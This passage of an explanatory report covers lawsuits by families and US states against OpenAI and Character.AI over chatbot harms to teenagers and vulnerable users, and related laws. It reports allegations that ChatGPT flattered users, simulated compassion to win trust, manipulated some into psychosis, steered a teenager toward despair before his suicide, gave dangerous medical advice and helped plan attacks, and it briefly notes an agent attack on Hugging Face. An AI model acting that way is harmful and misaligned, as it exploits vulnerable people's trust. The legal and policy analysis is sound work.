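Both sides' counts could be accurate. More than 100 referrals would be good evidence that a guardrail was working some of the time, but also evidence that the product had repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which makes the failure harder to blame on the user alone.

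The two sides also disagree about how much Adam was entitled to trust ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that it tells users not to rely on the chatbot's output without checking it. That warning helps someone who wants to confirm a date, but it does little for a teenager who confides in a chatbot, because he is relying on its apparent care for him, which he has no way to check.

Florida later cited Adam's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Raines' case does not seem to have reached a verdict by December 2026.

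### The coordinated California cases

California can assign similar lawsuits from different courts to one judge, who handles shared questions such as which internal documents the company must hand over. Each plaintiff still has a separate claim. The cases against OpenAI are called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

Before October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against technology companies, had worked with other lawyers to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of these are now in a coordinated proceeding. The group and its partners filed four more on 14 October and expect those to be added to it.

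Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the new cases. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. Hill had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, while Works wanted an authoritative source of information. A warning about factual mistakes might therefore have helped Works more than Hill.

The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. The lawsuit alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. An ordinary self-harm classifier might not have flagged the early conversations. One sensitive enough to flag them would probably also block a student writing an essay on pessimism.

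His father questions whether a chatbot should talk to children at all. In Tech Justice Law's announcement, he blamed his loss on OpenAI being free to talk to children, saying, "I can no longer talk to mine." An age limit would avoid having to tell dangerous philosophy from harmless philosophy, but only if OpenAI could reliably identify children. It would also take the chatbot away from teenagers who use it safely.

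Other plaintiffs have filed similar suits in California. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Canadian mother is suing over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit indicates the defences it is likely to use in these cases. The judge in the coordinated proceeding does not seem to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm.

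### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint's ten counts cover deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole). Nine of the counts name Altman personally.

Florida's most direct claim about trust is that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions and characteristics "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users". The state cites the chatbot's emotive language and use of "I" as evidence. Almost every chatbot writes in the first person, so the use of "I" alone is weak evidence of deception. It could be more persuasive evidence when combined with flattery and a memory of what the user has confided.

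To argue that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites research that found problems in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. That finding may undercut advertisements for ChatGPT as a research tool, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in crisis, so a court would need separate evidence for each promise about the product.

Florida and OpenAI have so far mostly fought over which court should hear the state's lawsuit. OpenAI moved it to federal court, and Florida asked to return it to Highlands County (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Some of Florida's claims rest on a federal law about children's data, but in September a federal judge held that this did not give the court jurisdiction over claims under state consumer law and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit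 Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On 28 September Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). It seems no decision had been made by early December.

### Nine more states

A group of state attorneys general opened a broad investigation of OpenAI in June. Miller (2026) reports in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that OpenAI confirmed it was cooperating and said its latest version of ChatGPT had more safeguards for vulnerable users. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general.

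Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say the product then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

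The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI may not reflect eight separate judgements that the evidence is strong, because the states share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That settlement gave the states a tested legal strategy and a financial reason to reuse it. The allegations could still be true, and separate courts could reach different conclusions about them.

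OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry rather than one company. The second point is reasonable, since no guardrail can catch everything harmful without also refusing harmless requests. But the states mainly complain that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered, and a company can avoid overpromising even if its guardrails are imperfect.

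The states also cite OpenAI's disclosures about its AI agents as evidence, including its admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Using disclosures as evidence could discourage companies from making such incidents public, although disclosure is one of the better ways to regain trust.

Oregon sued OpenAI separately on 17 November, in Multnomah County. The claim is for $2.035 billion, according to the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Oregon accuses OpenAI of endangering children and misleading their parents about safety. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

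Oregon's complaint also covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August with parental controls and stronger guardrails. The state alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the protections, that OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's consent, and that the teen version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health.

OpenAI already sends parents some safety notifications, so the dispute may be about when it should send them. If it alerted parents to every question, it would flag a pupil's biology homework on anorexia and might push some teenagers towards chatbots their parents can't monitor. If it sent alerts only for the clearest dangers, it would miss others. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB's request for comment on the suit.

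All nine suits were weeks old in early December, and no court had decided whether their allegations were true. The Canadian province of British Columbia had also sued OpenAI in September.

### Laws that would make suing easier

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring at-risk users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

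People injured by a breach of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law also helps plaintiffs by specifying which guardrails a company must have, which leaves less room to dispute what reasonable care required. A weakness is that some duties depend on what a company "knows" about a user's age, so a company that avoids finding out may escape duties that it would take on by checking.

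Several bills pending in Congress would go further. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings. If it passed, OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. If Congress doesn't pass a bill by early January, its supporters must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

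The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, though the company can rebut that presumption. These rules could matter a great deal in chatbot cases, where the developer holds the test results and the user's family may have only the conversations.

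Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are *entitled* to expect, so a developer can't escape liability just because scandals have lowered the public's expectations. It also can't make a defective product safe merely by listing its dangers, so a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" has limited value in a European injury case.

The new rules won't help people harmed by older products or the families in the existing American suits. A European court will still have to decide how much safety a chatbot's users are entitled to expect.

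### Whether the suits changed the products

Several changes followed lawsuits closely:

| Lawsuit | Later change | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Character.AI announces new protections for minors | Same day |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI announces plans for parental controls, then launches them | Same day; about five weeks |
| More families sue Character.AI, September 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | About six weeks |
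| Florida sues OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Two to three months |

The quickest responses are the weakest evidence that a lawsuit caused the work, because a new safety feature takes more than a few hours to design. The companies may have known that a suit was coming, or they may already have been working on the features and announced them sooner than planned. OpenAI said in September 2025 that work on its safeguards was already under way.

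Regulators and lawmakers were also putting pressure on chatbot developers at the time. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. California enacted its companion chatbot law the next month, and senators introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors. Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits.

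A company being sued has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs for changes it makes. Many of the news reports came from the suits, so the suits may also have influenced Character.AI indirectly. The company lost users by banning minors from its main feature, so it is less likely to have imposed the ban without outside pressure. The ban is therefore better evidence than a new settings page would be that suits and regulation together affected the company.

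Meta restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters exposed its internal rules, and announced parental controls for AI characters in October. Bad publicity and political attention can therefore lead to changes similar to those that follow a family's lawsuit over a death. The comparison is imperfect because Meta already faced many lawsuits over its social networks and could expect more.

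The lawsuits most likely made some changes come sooner and go further. There is much less evidence that the changes protect people. Parental controls don't protect a teenager whose parents don't switch them on or who uses another account, and Oregon alleges in its complaint that even the newest version is easy to bypass.

American courts try not to punish companies for such improvements. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later fix to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. The German court in the clinic case, by contrast, treated the repair as proof that the company controlled its chatbot. California's narrower rule doesn't cover strict product-liability claims, so plaintiffs there might still use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that a safer design was practical.

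The coordinated California cases could also reveal why OpenAI made the changes. If the judge orders the company to hand over internal messages, they may show when engineers began work on parental controls and whether managers approved them before or after the first family sued.
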